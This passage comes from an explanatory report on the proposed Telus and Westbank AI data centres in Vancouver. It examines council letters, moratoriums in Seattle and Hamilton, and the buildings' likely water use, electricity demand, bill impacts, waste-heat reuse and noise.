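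This is a good objection to the idea that location alone makes data sovereign. It is weaker against the original plan, because Telus, a Canadian company, would have run the computers itself. How well the objection applied to that plan would have depended largely on how much Telus relied on American cloud firms and which American companies rented space on its machines.

Telus's press release promised "zero foreign dependency", according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver AI data centre proposal opposition*. This overclaim made Telus's argument harder to defend, because the promise can't be literally true of buildings full of American-designed Nvidia chips. One of the opposing letters likewise notes that no Canadian company supplies the chips AI development needs.

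Plant defended the project but conceded that a Canadian address is not enough to establish sovereignty, because ownership, operational control, contracts and supply chains matter too. He saw these as reasons to examine the project closely rather than reject it, since Canada cannot have its own computing capacity without putting it somewhere. The project belonged to a Canadian telecommunications company, and his argument would be weaker if the operator were foreign.

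### The letters to council

Plant's letter was one of three in favour of the Mount Pleasant rezoning that council received between 14 and 20 July, ahead of a planned public hearing. The City of Vancouver's file for that week also contains 174 letters against it. More than a quarter of the opponents gave Mount Pleasant as their neighbourhood, and about a tenth said they lived outside Vancouver. People who feel strongly are much more likely to write, so the ratio of 174 to three is a poor measure of opinion in the city as a whole. Not all the letters were independent. Two are identical, and a long one seems to have come from a published guide, since it contains stray page numbers.

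The written comments vary widely in quality. Some people wrote one line, or just the word "oppose". A writer from outside Vancouver more or less called data centres the devil in machine form. Others made requests that council could reasonably have granted. One resident who lives a short walk from the site opposed the rezoning "unless and until" the city completed and shared an assessment of noise, traffic and energy use. Another said she did not know whether the worries about noise and water were justified, that the internet was full of misinformation, and that the city should provide the answers.

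Those two opponents held positions close to Plant's. He wanted approval in principle, but with noise modelling for the worst case at night, a firm estimate of drinking water use, details of the backup generators and annual reports on the heat actually delivered to neighbours. He also wanted Westbank to produce accurate floor plans first.

Writers on both sides made claims that were false or had no evidence behind them.

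| Claim | Side | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant would be a 100 MW site | Against | False. Telus gave 26 MW and the application up to 40 MW. The 100 MW figure is for West Georgia. |
| A site this size uses as much power as 100,000 homes | Against | Far too high. Running at 40 MW all year would match about 32,000 homes, using household figures that another opponent quoted. |
| A data centre wastes as much water as a whole city like Vancouver | Against | False for these buildings. Telus's estimate works out to about 50 litres a year per Vancouver resident. Even ten times that would be nowhere near the city's use. |
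| Data centres cause cancer, kill bees and make cows give birth to dead calves | Against | Unsupported. The writers cited no study that shows any of this. |
| The project would take away homes | Against | False. The building contains offices. |
| City money would pay for it | Against | Unsupported. This is a private project, and even Ottawa had committed no money when Telus announced it. |
| New York City has a one-year ban | Against | Unsupported. The writer may have meant Seattle. |
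| New data centres are silent from outside | For | Unsupported. The city had not yet reviewed the detailed noise design. |
| The project would help keep housing affordable | For | Unsupported. It includes no homes. |
| Owners have a right to develop their land as they like | For | False. Zoning limits that right, which is why Westbank needed council's approval. |

Opponents made more of the errors, but they also wrote nearly all the letters. Two of the three supporters made at least one error.

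### Two attempts at a moratorium

A Mount Pleasant resident told council on 17 July that other municipalities were pausing approvals and that Vancouver should do the same. She was right about Seattle. The council in Hamilton, Ontario, had voted down a pause two days earlier, although some people believed it had passed one.

#### Seattle

Reports emerged in April that four companies had approached Seattle's electricity utility about five large data centres. Together, the centres could have drawn 369 MW, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. The council then voted 9–0 on 9 June for a data centre moratorium, which the mayor signed two days later (Seattle City Clerk, 2026).

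The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) is much narrower than a full ban on data centres. For 365 days, the city will not accept, process or approve applications for data centres with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW). Existing sites may still expand by up to that amount. The council can renew the pause for six months at a time. City departments have deadlines for proposing rules on electricity, water, zoning and community benefits, and the council expects to act on the zoning by March 2027.

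This is close to what COPE wanted, but it includes a date and conditions that the city can meet by itself. Seattle also has an advantage because it owns its electricity utility and sets the rates, while Vancouver depends on the province for both.

Seattle's threshold would cover both Vancouver buildings if their applications were new, but it might not stop West Georgia, where the zoning permission is already in place. It was also unclear whether Seattle's moratorium could stop a data centre that Digital Realty applied to build 11 days before the vote, GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reported.

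The Seattle Times' opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called the vote symbolic politics with real costs. It quoted Debora Juarez, a councillor, as saying that she would stop AI and data centre development entirely if she could. In the council's press release, Juarez correctly said that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers".

#### Hamilton

Hamilton's council voted 15–1 on 24 June to have staff draft an interim control by-law, which in Ontario freezes a land use while the municipality studies it. Councillors also refused, 14–2, to exempt smaller academic sites such as a research data centre planned at McMaster Innovation Park, according to The Public Record's *Horwath calls special council meeting to hear from AI data centre proponents* (2026). Nrinder Nann, the councillor behind the pause, said, "We need good rules first," in The Canadian Press' *Hamilton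 data centre pause survives first council vote, exemption rejected* (2026).

The June vote was only an instruction to write the by-law. Trent University's interview with Pasek, dated 9 July, incorrectly says that Hamilton had approved a one-year moratorium, and Phan Nay made the same mistake the next day, writing that the policy had passed.

On 15 July council rejected the finished by-law, 6–10. Councillors had just met privately with the city's lawyers for more than two hours. After that meeting, The Public Record reported, the city solicitor announced that provincial planning law would exempt McMaster University's data centre, one of the best-known projects in the city, whatever council decided.

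Tammy Hwang, a councillor who opposed very large data centres, said the legal advice had decided her vote against the pause. Cameron Kroetsch heard the same advice but voted for the pause. Other opponents of the pause warned of legal challenges and lost investment in a city hit hard by steel tariffs, as Omstead (2026) reported in *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres*. Mayor Andrea Horwath made the sovereignty argument, saying the two non-profit projects planned for Hamilton would let Canadian institutions stop buying computing from American companies.

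Staff are still working on rules, but developers don't have to wait for them. Nann told Water Canada that an application "can come forward tomorrow" (*Hamilton Council rejects landmark data centre pause*).

Other Ontario municipalities still pursued pauses after Hamilton's vote. Mississauga's council told staff on 30 July to draft a pause of up to a year, according to the City of Mississauga's *Mississauga moves to pause data centre development* (2026). Oakville passed a one-year pause on 11 August. The Town of Oakville's *Oakville Council approves Interim Control By-law to support further study* (2026) says the pause will give the town time to review its planning rules on noise, emissions, energy and water.

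## How much water would the data centres use?

Based on Telus's figures, the two Vancouver data centres would use about 33 million litres of water a year, roughly as much as 275 of the region's residents. That is very little for a region of three million people. But Telus never published its calculations, and water use depends partly on equipment that neither Telus nor Westbank has described.

### How cooling uses up water

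Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre must remove day and night. Usually, air or liquid first carries the heat away from the servers, and then cooling units outside the server rooms release it, as Arup's *Data Centre Futures* describes.

Water consumption depends mostly on the second step. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles through moving air and some of it evaporates. This removes heat efficiently, because evaporating one litre absorbs nearly 0.7 kilowatt-hours. But the vapour drifts away, so the operator has to keep adding water. Many operators use drinking water because contaminants in other sources can clog the equipment, according to National Magazine's *Data's dark, thirsty side*. The article says an average mid-sized data centre uses about 300,000 gallons a day, or about 1.1 million litres if these are US gallons.

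The alternative is to keep the liquid sealed in pipes and blow outdoor air over them, as in a car radiator. The operator fills the pipes once and tops them up occasionally. This method uses more electricity because the fans have to move a lot of air, and refrigeration machines may also have to run on hot days. Telus planned to reduce this electricity use by piping liquid directly to the chips. Chips can tolerate fairly warm coolant, which outdoor air can cool for most of the year.

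However, "closed loop" describes only how the liquid circulates, and a closed loop at the chips can still pass its heat to a rooftop cooling tower that evaporates water. Telus told Phan Nay, for *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?* (2026), that its system would absorb heat without letting water evaporate. But Kieran McConnell, the president of Creative Energy, which operates the steam plant, told Phan Nay that in "extreme scenarios" some surplus heat might have to go through a more conventional cooling system. He did not say whether that system would evaporate water.

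A data centre could obey Vancouver's building by-law and still evaporate a great deal of water. When residents raised water use during the Mount Pleasant rezoning, City of Vancouver staff replied in one sentence that the by-law sets requirements for recirculating cooling water. According to the summary in the City of Vancouver's *Vancouver Building By-law 2025* (2025), the by-law bans once-through cooling, in which water passes through a building once and goes down the drain. It allows cooling towers, which evaporate water, if they have an operating permit, and the monthly reports it requires are about *Legionella* bacteria.

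### The 33 million litre calculation

Telus said its design would use 90 per cent less water than a traditional data centre, saving about 300 million litres a year at full scale. By those figures, a traditional centre would use about 333 million litres a year and Telus's design about 33 million, or about 91,000 litres a day.

Metro Vancouver supplies an average of one billion litres of water a day to more than three million people, or about 330 litres per resident, including the water that businesses use. At 33 million litres a year, the two data centres would use as much water as 275 average residents, or less than 0.01 per cent of the region's supply.

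Torin LaRocque, who founded the protest group, underestimated the water use by a factor of about 65 compared with Telus's figures. In May he told Daily Hive that 60,000 GPUs would use over 1,400 litres of water if each handled one AI prompt a day. That is about 23 millilitres per prompt, which is within the range of a 2023 study that Phan Nay cites, but a busy GPU handles far more than one prompt a day.

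Comparisons between data centres' water use and people's are easy to skew. In Nanaimo, on Vancouver Island, the city compared a proposed data centre's peak use of 69,000 litres a day to the demand of roughly 60 people. The City of Nanaimo's *City statement on the proposed data centre and water usage* explains that this assumes 1,135 litres per person, the amount engineers plan for on the busiest day of the year. At Metro Vancouver's average use per person, the same amount would supply about 210 people. Nanaimo's method is reasonable for sizing pipes, but it makes a data centre's water use look small.

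### What could change the figure

#### The baseline

The figure of 333 million litres for a "traditional" data centre is the least certain, because Telus did not describe the one it had in mind. It doesn't look inflated, since it comes to about 910,000 litres a day, a little less than National Magazine's mid-sized example.

If anything, the baseline of 333 million litres looks low for buildings of this size. Evaporating that much water would remove the heat from about 26 MW of computers running all year. The two Vancouver buildings together would draw up to 126 MW, and cooling them entirely by evaporation would take about 1.6 billion litres a year. Telus may have assumed that a traditional data centre in Vancouver's mild climate would need evaporation for only part of the year, or that the computers would often be idle. It may also have calculated the saving for a smaller load. Its figure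 for Mount Pleasant alone is 26 MW, though the match may be a coincidence. If the right baseline is 1.6 billion litres and the 90 per cent cut still holds, the buildings would use about 160 million litres a year, which is nearly five times the usual estimate but still less than 0.05 per cent of the region's supply.

#### Which buildings, and how big a cut

TELUS made the 90 per cent claim in a passage about its Vancouver facilities, so the figure probably leaves out Kamloops. But iNFOnews.ca applies it to "the BC facilities" and describes the cut as "up to" 90 per cent, so the actual cut could be smaller. If the saving is 300 million litres and the cut is 80 per cent, the remaining use would be 75 million litres, compared with about 33 million at 90 per cent.

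Nor would Telus's promise necessarily apply to whoever runs the buildings now. Westbank's new partner may choose a different cooling system.

#### Hot days

Daily water use could peak well above the yearly average of 91,000 litres. A sealed system with air coolers should need hardly any water after the first filling, so the purpose of the remaining 33 million litres is unclear. Some may be for washrooms, cleaning and topping up the pipes. If most of it is for extra cooling in hot weather, the buildings would use it at the worst time of year. If both ran at full power and lost all their heat by evaporation, they would use about 4.5 million litres a day, and 33 million litres would last about a week.

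That is a worst case rather than a forecast, and there is no public evidence that Westbank plans to cool the buildings this way. That amount would be only 0.3 per cent of the region's water use on a summer day.

#### Recycled water and rain

Telus had plans to use recycled water from the BC Place stadium, and told BetaKit that it was exploring ways to use Vancouver's rainfall. Either would reduce the demand for drinking water, but Telus gave no volumes and did not say whether the 90 per cent figure already included these sources. The stadium is next to the West Georgia site, so its water would be much less practical for Mount Pleasant. Vancouver gets the least rain in summer, when the buildings would need the most cooling, so Westbank would have to store rainwater.

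#### Water for electricity

The calculation leaves out the water that power stations use. Most of BC Hydro's electricity comes from dams, where nearly all the water flows through the turbines and back into the river, though some evaporates from the reservoirs. None of the companies or governments involved seems to have published an estimate of that loss. The largest dams are on the Peace and Columbia rivers, far from Vancouver's drinking water supply, so the loss matters for the environment but has little to do with whether residents can water their lawns.

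The table compares these amounts with those for two other Canadian data centres. Fishman reports that Microsoft's data centre in Etobicoke, part of Toronto, has approval to use up to 39.75 litres per second for cooling.

| Case | Litres a day |
|---|---|
| LaRocque's estimate for Vancouver | 1,400 |
| Nanaimo data centre, peak day | 69,000 |
| Vancouver data centres, average from Telus's figures | 91,000 |
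| Vancouver data centres, average with the 1.6 billion litre baseline | 450,000 |
| Microsoft data centre in Etobicoke, approved maximum | 3.4 million |
| Vancouver data centres, full evaporation at full power | 4.5 million |
| Metro Vancouver, average supply | 1 billion |

The city's file on Mount Pleasant doesn't narrow the range much. Staff concluded that the site needed no water main upgrade, based on flow figures an engineering firm submitted in January 2025. This shows that the pipes are big enough for the building, including for fighting fires, but not how much water the building would use in a year.

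### The water restrictions of 2026

Metro Vancouver's Stage 2 water restrictions banned all lawn watering from 1 May. Mountain snow melts slowly, which keeps the reservoirs full for longer. The snowpack was about half of normal earlier in the spring, according to the City of Vancouver, and below 15 per cent of the historical average by the start of June.

Stage 3 followed on 8 June. Under its rules, residents could not:

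- water lawns, or use sprinklers and soaker hoses on other plants
- fill or top up pools, hot tubs and fountains
- wash cars or boats at home, apart from windows, lights and other parts that matter for safety
- wash driveways and pavements, except in limited circumstances

They could still water vegetable gardens at any time, and trees, shrubs and flowers by hand or with drip irrigation.

Drought was part of the reason for Stage 3, but the reservoirs were at typical levels in June, and Global News attributed it largely to a pipe, the First Narrows Crossing, which had been out of service since the previous autumn. The pipe brings water from the Capilano and Seymour reservoirs, and crews were working on a new tunnel under Stanley Park. Without the pipe, Metro Vancouver wanted to keep daily use below 1.4 billion litres, because higher demand could lower the water pressure that firefighters rely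 on.

The region managed this in early June, and it used 1.22 billion litres on Friday 12 June, according to Depner (2026) in *Metro Vancouver is asked to meet and exceed water restrictions*. Voice Online's *Metro Vancouver urges water conservation leading into hot weekend* reported that daily use was below 1.2 billion litres on rainy days and just over 1.3 billion on warm ones, mainly because people use more water outdoors when it is warm. The difference between a rainy day and a warm one, at least 100 million litres, would supply the data centres for three years on Telus's figures.

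The pipe reopened earlier than expected, and the region returned to Stage 2 water restrictions on 16 July. Residents could again wash their cars at home and top up their pools, but still could not water their lawns, according to The Canadian Press's *Metro Vancouver to lift Stage 3 water restrictions* (2026). The dry weather had not ended, and two days earlier the province had warned of elevated drought conditions, including in the Vancouver area, according to Ali's *B.C. issues drought warning urging reduction in water usage* (2026).

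Neither data centre was running that summer. The pipe closure was temporary, so the low snowpack is a better guide to summers when the centres would be running.

### Is 33 million litres unfair in a drought?

COPE's Solomon Yi-Kieran told Phan Nay that even if Telus's figures were completely right, the buildings would still use 33 million litres, which was "not really fair" during a drought with water restrictions. Emily Lowan similarly complained to Fishman that British Columbians were being told to stop watering their plants and take shorter showers while technology billionaires profited. Lowan exaggerated the rules, at least for Vancouver, where even Stage 3 allowed people to water plants by hand and did not restrict showers.

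Telus responded that its Vancouver buildings would "set a new global standard for sustainable AI infrastructure", Daily Hive reported. A 90 per cent cut is plausible for a design that avoids most evaporation. The "global standard" claim is harder to believe, because closed loops are not new. The Government of Alberta's *AI data centres and water* describes them as an option for newer data centres, and Arup puts the share of data centres with some form of liquid cooling at 22 per cent. Telus's percentage saving is relative to worse data centres, so it doesn't answer the objection from Yi-Kieran, who was comparing the buildings with no data centre at all.

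Yi-Kieran's argument is weak if it is about the amount of water, because cancelling both buildings would have made no noticeable difference to the restrictions. Many opponents wanted housing at Mount Pleasant instead. At Nanaimo's estimate of 1.7 people per flat, a block of about 160 flats would use about as much water as the two data centres combined. Few of them would call that unfair, because they think homes are worth the water and AI is not. That is a respectable view, but it is mainly an objection to AI.

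The argument is stronger when it concerns the water restrictions rather than the amount of water used. Residents faced bans on particular uses of water, and the regional restrictions on businesses likewise covered outdoor uses such as lawns, fountains and washing pavements. Metro Vancouver did not mention cooling water in its announcement, so a data centre, like any office or restaurant, could presumably have carried on as normal. But a data centre might use most of its water in heatwaves, so it could reasonably have its own drought plan.

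Ethan Plant asked for one in his letter supporting the Mount Pleasant rezoning, which is in the City of Vancouver file. He also wanted the building's water use measured after it opened. Councillor Maloney proposed yearly public disclosure. The draft rezoning conditions contain pages of requirements on waste heat but don't limit water use.

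## What would they do to power supply, heat and noise?

The three sites in Telus's May plan would use about 1,314 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity if they ran at full power all year. That is 2.3 per cent of what BC Hydro sold in the province in the year to March 2026, so the grid could probably cope. Heat and noise would mostly affect the neighbours and are much harder to judge, because Telus and Westbank have published so little about either.

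### How big is the load?

BC Hydro's *2025/26 Annual Service Plan Report* (2026) lists domestic sales of 58,371 GWh that year and average use of 9,468 kilowatt-hours per household account. The table applies those two figures to the loads in the plan. The results are upper limits because they are based on every site running at full load all year.

| Load | GWh a year | Share of BC Hydro's sales | Average BC homes |
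|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, Telus's figure (26 MW) | 228 | 0.4% | 24,000 |
| Mount Pleasant, rezoning application (40 MW) | 350 | 0.6% | 37,000 |
| West Georgia (100 MW) | 876 | 1.5% | 93,000 |
| Power already secured for all three sites (85 MW) | 745 | 1.3% | 79,000 |
| All three sites (150 MW) | 1,314 | 2.3% | 139,000 |

The full load of 150 MW is about a quarter of the output of Site C, the large dam that BC Hydro finished in August 2025. BC Hydro's sales grew by more than that, about 1,600 GWh, in the last year. But 150 MW is a lot for one project. BC Hydro's chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, has said that the utility's largest industrial customer draws the same amount, although EnergyNow (2026) also quotes her as saying that projects of 300 to 600 MW are now coming forward.

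BC Hydro expects demand to rise by 20 per cent by 2030, partly because of AI and data centres. The provincial utilities regulator accepted the utility's supply plan on 27 October 2026, according to BC Hydro's *2025 Integrated Resource Plan*. EnergyNow reports that the latest demand forecast for fiscal 2030 is 2,700 GWh higher than the previous year's, an increase about twice the size of the whole Telus plan. Clean Energy Canada's *BC Hydro’s new plan plays it too safe for an electrified future* argues that even the plan's high scenario doesn't fully allow for new industrial loads. If so, the Vancouver buildings would be a small part of a larger shortage.

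The grid is under the most strain on cold winter evenings. Demand peaked at 9,945 MW in 2025/26, and the data centres' 150 MW would have added 1.5 per cent. The peak two years earlier was 11,363 MW, so ordinary variation between years can be several times larger than the data centres' demand.

#### Is the power clean?

Telus told Daily Hive that the data centres would run on 98 per cent renewable energy. The number matches an old BC Hydro claim about the power it generates, but BC Hydro also buys power. In 2025/26 its imports exceeded its exports by 4,344 GWh, about 7 per cent of domestic sales, and some of that electricity may have come from fossil fuels. The utility is also keeping two gas-fired plants running to meet near-term needs. Until new supply catches up, extra demand in Vancouver could increase imports or reduce exports, so the renewable share is probably lower than 98 per cent.

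In the same statement, Telus also wrongly said its design was 80 per cent more energy-efficient than a traditional data centre. It told Phan Nay that the saving was 80 per cent of the energy used for cooling. Cooling takes an estimated 38 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy, according to Corporate Knights' *Companies are finding creative ways to use heat from data centres* (2026). Cutting that by 80 per cent would save roughly a third of the building's total.

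#### The household comparisons

A Council of Canadians toolkit, which Vancity Lookout cites, equates 50 MW with the electricity use of 37,500 homes. This implies nearly 11,700 kilowatt-hours per home a year, which may be reasonable for Canada as a whole but understates the number of homes in British Columbia that 50 MW could supply. At the BC average, the number would be about 46,000. BC Hydro uses a round 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home in *Ready When You Are* (2026), which gives about 44,000.

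Phan Nay wrote that 150 MW could "heat" 85,000 BC homes. That number is too low for average homes, but it could be about right for homes with electric heating. At 40 MW, the Mount Pleasant data centre would use as much power as 37,000 homes, based on BC Hydro's average. One letter to council claimed 100,000 homes, which is far too high.

#### Who holds the 85 MW?

BC Hydro would not tell Phan Nay how it had divided the secured power between the sites, calling the information commercially sensitive. Data Center Map's *150 West Georgia*, an industry directory listing, shows a BC Hydro commitment of 39 MW for the downtown building. Adding 26 MW for Mount Pleasant and the 20 MW that Telus now plans for Kamloops brings the total to exactly 85 MW. This split is plausible, but the match may be a coincidence, and a directory listing is weak evidence.

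It is also unclear whether Westbank's new partner can use the power that Telus said it had secured. If it cannot, the partner may have to compete for a new supply and pay more for it.

### Would other customers pay more?

A large new customer can raise other people's bills through the cost of wires and the cost of power.

The wires include the cables, transformers and substations that connect a building, and sometimes bigger lines further away. If the new customer doesn't pay the full cost, BC Hydro recovers the rest from its other customers. The rules for sharing these costs date from 1991 for customers on the high-voltage transmission network. The regulator told BC Hydro in February 2025 to apply for an update, which BC Hydro planned to do in May 2026. BC Hydro changed its policy for connections to the local distribution network in July 2025, and new customers' share of project costs has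 since fallen by about 10 per cent on average. The change was meant to help housing and electrification, but it leaves other customers with more to pay.

No one has published a breakdown of what connecting either Vancouver building would cost. Councillor Sean Orr was still asking in June who would pay for grid upgrades.

Power from new sources can cost more than power from old dams, and BC Hydro combines the costs of both and recovers them from all its customers. If a data centre pays less than it costs to supply, other customers make up the difference. If it pays more, the extra helps cover BC Hydro's fixed costs, and other customers' bills can fall slightly.

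In 2025/26 households paid an average of 12.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, small industrial and commercial customers 11.0 cents and large industrial customers 6.8 cents. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *BC Hydro’s draft integrated resources plan and the future of energy policy* argues that other customers are likely to end up subsidising large resource industries, which don't expect to pay the full cost of new supply. There is a subsidy wherever new supply costs more than the customer pays for it, but a low price alone doesn't prove one, since a big customer with steady demand costs less to serve.

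#### BC Hydro's assurance

When Phan Nay asked whether the data centres would affect people's power bills, BC Hydro spokesperson Susie Rieder replied, "The short answer is no." She gave three reasons:

- BC Hydro and the province limit how much power goes to high-demand users
- they favour the projects that bring the most benefit to the province
- new data centres have to pay a premium

The premium is the most direct protection for other customers, but it does not apply to the Telus sites' first 85 MW. Rieder told Phan Nay that the sites had already secured that power and would pay standard rates for it, without entering the province's new competition. An expansion beyond 85 MW might come under the new terms.

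Those terms are fairly mild on price. BC Hydro (2026) set a minimum bid of 10 per cent above the standard rate. That would be about 7.5 cents at the average large industrial price, still well below what small businesses pay. Data centres must also cut at least 10 per cent of their load when BC Hydro asks, without compensation. They must be available for at least 36 of these cuts a year, each lasting at least four hours, or 144 hours in total. The cuts save very little energy but could help on a cold evening.

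Quebec is considering a much larger increase. In October its regulator was reviewing a proposal by Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, to double what data centres pay (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Consultants for Hydro-Québec defend proposal to double energy costs for data centres*). BC Hydro, by contrast, used to attract data centres with "discounted rates", according to its old marketing page *Power smart data centers*.

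#### How much could it add to a bill?

For a rough estimate, suppose the data centres paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour less than their power cost to supply, a pessimistic assumption that puts the cost of new supply at nearly 12 cents. At 85 MW, the shortfall would be about $37 million a year. Spread over all of BC Hydro's domestic sales, it would add about $6 to the average household's yearly bill of roughly $1,220. At 150 MW, it would add about $11.

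So Rieder's answer is close to right for these buildings, leaving aside the unknown cost of grid upgrades. It is less reliable for the whole industry, because with the same gap, the 400 MW that the province is offering to new data centres would add about $28 a year.

Her answer is also hard to test soon, because the province has fixed BC Hydro's average rate increase at 3.75 per cent a year until March 2027. Any extra cost would show up in rates after that, and it would reach customers across the province, because BC Hydro does not charge people more for living near a data centre.

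Pembina Institute's *Footing the Bill* (2026) estimates that a single Meta data centre could cost the average Alberta household an extra $267 to $462 a year between 2027 and 2031. This estimate is a poor guide to Vancouver because Alberta has a competitive wholesale market, where one very large buyer can push up the price for everyone. BC Hydro sells mostly at regulated rates and owns most of its generation.

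COPE's Solomon Yi-Kieran told The Martlet that going ahead without a reliable way to protect bills was "a gamble" with people's cost of living. The risk from these two buildings alone looks small, though BC Hydro could make it easier to judge by publishing the connection costs.

### How would the heat reach buildings?

More than 95 per cent of the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, according to a letter by Sullivan (2025), a Virginia legislator. Corporate Knights describes this heat as low-grade, meaning below 100°C, which suits heating and hot water better than most other uses.

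#### Mount Pleasant

The city's False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility heats 47 buildings, including homes for more than 10,000 people. Its main source is a plant under the Cambie Bridge that recovers heat from sewage, and gas boilers help in cold weather. The data centre would add its heat roughly like this:

1. Coolant picks up heat at the chips and passes it to a separate water loop through a heat exchanger, so the two liquids never mix.
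2. Heat pumps probably raise the temperature, if the water is not hot enough for the city's network.
3. Pipes carry the heat out through equipment rooms in the upper basement to the city's main under Quebec Street.
4. Equipment in each customer's building transfers the heat to the radiators and hot water taps, and the cooler water flows back.

The City of Vancouver's draft conditions would require this system to work before anyone occupies the building, and to last as long as the data centre does. They would also bar Westbank from recovering the cost of the equipment through the utility's rates. The conditions are strong, but they can't create demand for the heat.

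The utility supplied 63,000 megawatt-hours of heat last year. At 26 MW, the data centre would produce about 216,000, more than three times as much. The sewage plant already provides 41,000 of the utility's total. If the plant keeps running, the data centre could replace only the other 22,000 or so, which is about a tenth of the heat it would produce. At 40 MW, the share would be smaller.

Heat supply and demand match much better in cold weather. The sewage plant can produce 9.8 MW and the gas boilers 28 MW, so on the coldest days the network might use most of the data centre's heat. The city also hopes the new source will help the utility expand. To use all the heat over a year, though, the network would have to be several times larger and include customers who need heat in summer.

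#### West Georgia

The downtown data centre would sit on top of Creative Energy's steam plant, whose customers include St. Paul's Hospital and the central library. Telus told iNFOnews.ca that waste heat could replace natural gas in nearby buildings.

The connection is harder here because the network carries steam, and low-grade heat can't directly bring water to the 100°C it needs to boil at normal pressure. The heat could warm the water before it enters the boilers, or powerful heat pumps could raise the heat to a higher temperature. Creative Energy could also move some customers from steam to hot water. It isn't clear which method the project would use, and the choice largely determines how much gas it would save.

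Creative Energy's president, Kieran McConnell, told Phan Nay that the heat would replace gas the plant already burns, with "a net positive effect on the environment". He is probably right about the heating plant if the connection works. But Westbank partly owns Creative Energy, so he is not an independent judge of the project. He was also comparing a data centre that reuses its heat with today's gas boilers, and an opponent would want to count the data centre's electricity too.

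According to Data Center Knowledge, the regulator approved an earlier Telus project to heat and cool a new Vancouver development with waste heat from a neighbouring site. In Markham, Ontario, an Equinix data centre warms condos, schools and a university, according to Rob Thornton, president of the International District Energy Association. He says city data centres that export heat are typically 10 to 20 MW. Mount Pleasant would be a little above that range or double it, and West Georgia at least five times larger.

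#### The 150,000 homes

Telus said the two Vancouver buildings would heat the equivalent of 150,000 homes. Together they would produce about 1,050 GWh of heat a year at full power, or 7,000 kilowatt-hours per home, which is believable for a small, well-insulated flat. But the claim holds only if the networks use nearly all the heat, including in summer, and the Mount Pleasant network could currently use only a fraction of it. Telus gave the figure as an equivalent and did not name 150,000 homes that would get the heat.

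### Where would the heat go in summer?

In summer, buildings still need hot water but hardly any heating, while the computers produce about as much heat as in winter. The operator has to release any heat the networks can't take, probably from the roof.

McConnell said that this might happen in "extreme scenarios", but at Mount Pleasant, at least, it would probably be routine. Even if the city shut down the sewage plant and took only data centre heat, it would need an average of about 7 MW over the year, while the computers would produce about 25 MW. The city also anticipates a surplus. Its draft conditions would require Westbank to offer heat to the network whenever the network can accept it, before releasing the rest. McConnell runs the downtown network, where demand is different, so he may be right about West Georgia. Checking this would require the steam network's monthly heat demand.

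Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks east of the Mount Pleasant site, told Vancity Lookout that many people she knows in the area have no air conditioning and rely on open windows and doors. She worried that residents would be left with extra heat. Torin LaRocque complained that Vancouver had stopped handing out "cool kits" of spray bottles, cooling towels and hats for heatwaves while considering buildings that would add heat.

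On a summer day when the network took no heat, a 26 MW data centre would release about nine times as much heat as strong midday sun delivers to the whole Mount Pleasant lot (2.8 MW, at about 1,000 watts per square metre), and it would continue all night. Spread over a square kilometre, that heat comes to only 26 watts per square metre, and warm air from a roof rises and mixes with the wind. The effect on air temperature may be noticeable next to the building and negligible a few blocks away, but it would take an airflow study to find out, and the rezoning report does not include one.

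### How loud would the buildings be?

Liquid-cooled chips need fewer small fans inside the servers, but the building still has to get rid of the heat. Outdoor coolers that don't evaporate water need large fans, so saving water can mean more noise. The fans would work hardest on hot nights, when people like Cameron have their windows open. She mentioned "industrial fan noise" as well as heat.

The plans for Mount Pleasant put extra mechanical equipment on the roof, with a screen around it. City staff discussed the screen as a way to improve the view from the street, but didn't say in their report whether it would block sound. Telus told Phan Nay that soundproofing and acoustic engineering would prevent noise pollution "to the greatest extent possible". That promise contains no number, so no one could enforce it as a limit.

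#### The by-law amendment

The rezoning comes with a one-line amendment to the Noise Control By-law that would place 111 East 5th Avenue in the "Intermediate Zone", one of the categories that determine how much noise a site may make. The amendment seems routine, since the rezoning gives the property its own zone, which then needs a noise category. The staff report does not state the decibel limits or estimate whether the data centre would meet them, and the amendment sets no special limit for a building that runs all night.

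Staff answered residents' concerns about noise in one sentence, which said that the by-law regulates noise from industrial sites. This is true, but a resident would want to know before construction whether the building can comply, because making the machines quieter after they are installed is likely to be difficult and expensive.

#### Backup generators

Data centres usually keep backup generators, often diesel ones, for power cuts and test them regularly. The generators are louder than the cooling fans and produce exhaust, but they run for far fewer hours. The city leaves backup power to the development permit stage, so residents do not yet know how many generators there would be, what fuel they would burn or when Westbank would test them.

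To back up the full 40 MW at Mount Pleasant, Westbank would need about 13 to 20 units of 2 or 3 MW each. It might install far fewer, since some AI work can stop during a power cut and resume later.

BC Hydro's terms for new data centres could increase the number of hours their generators run. An operator that has to reduce its demand on the grid can slow down its computers or, if the rules and its permits allow, start its generators.

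#### Measurements from other data centres

Published sound measurements from comparable data centres in cities are hard to find, so there is little direct evidence for residents' fears or for Telus's reassurance. The closest local evidence would come from Vancouver's existing data centres. Vancity Lookout reports that Mount Pleasant already has two, though most data centres in the region are much smaller than the planned ones or do not specialise in AI.

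Lucy Maloney proposed in a failed council motion that staff report any noise complaints about existing data centres, according to Asian Pacific Post's *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*. This would have been an easy first step, and a long list of complaints would have been a useful warning. A lack of complaints about small data centres, though, would be little evidence of how much noise a 40 MW one would make.

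A Toronto motion offers a more direct model. It calls for officials to arrange an independent review of the noise study for a data centre expansion at 3650 Danforth Avenue, according to the City of Toronto. For Mount Pleasant, a noise study would need the make and number of the fans, their speed on the hottest night and the existing sound level at the nearest bedroom windows. That sound level can be measured before Westbank names its new partner or chooses any equipment.

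## How did the City of Vancouver respond?

On 30 June, three days after the second march, city planning staff recommended that council approve the Mount Pleasant data centre. On 15 July, council voted down a motion by Councillor Lucy Maloney for an independent study of the data centre's effects before the decision. The newly elected council unanimously passed a similar motion in November, after Telus had left the project.

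### What the city controls

The City of Vancouver controls land use, while BC Hydro and the province decide who gets electricity and what it costs. The city's zoning by-law lists the permitted uses of each property and limits the size of its buildings. An owner who wants something else has to apply for a rezoning, and the elected council decides.

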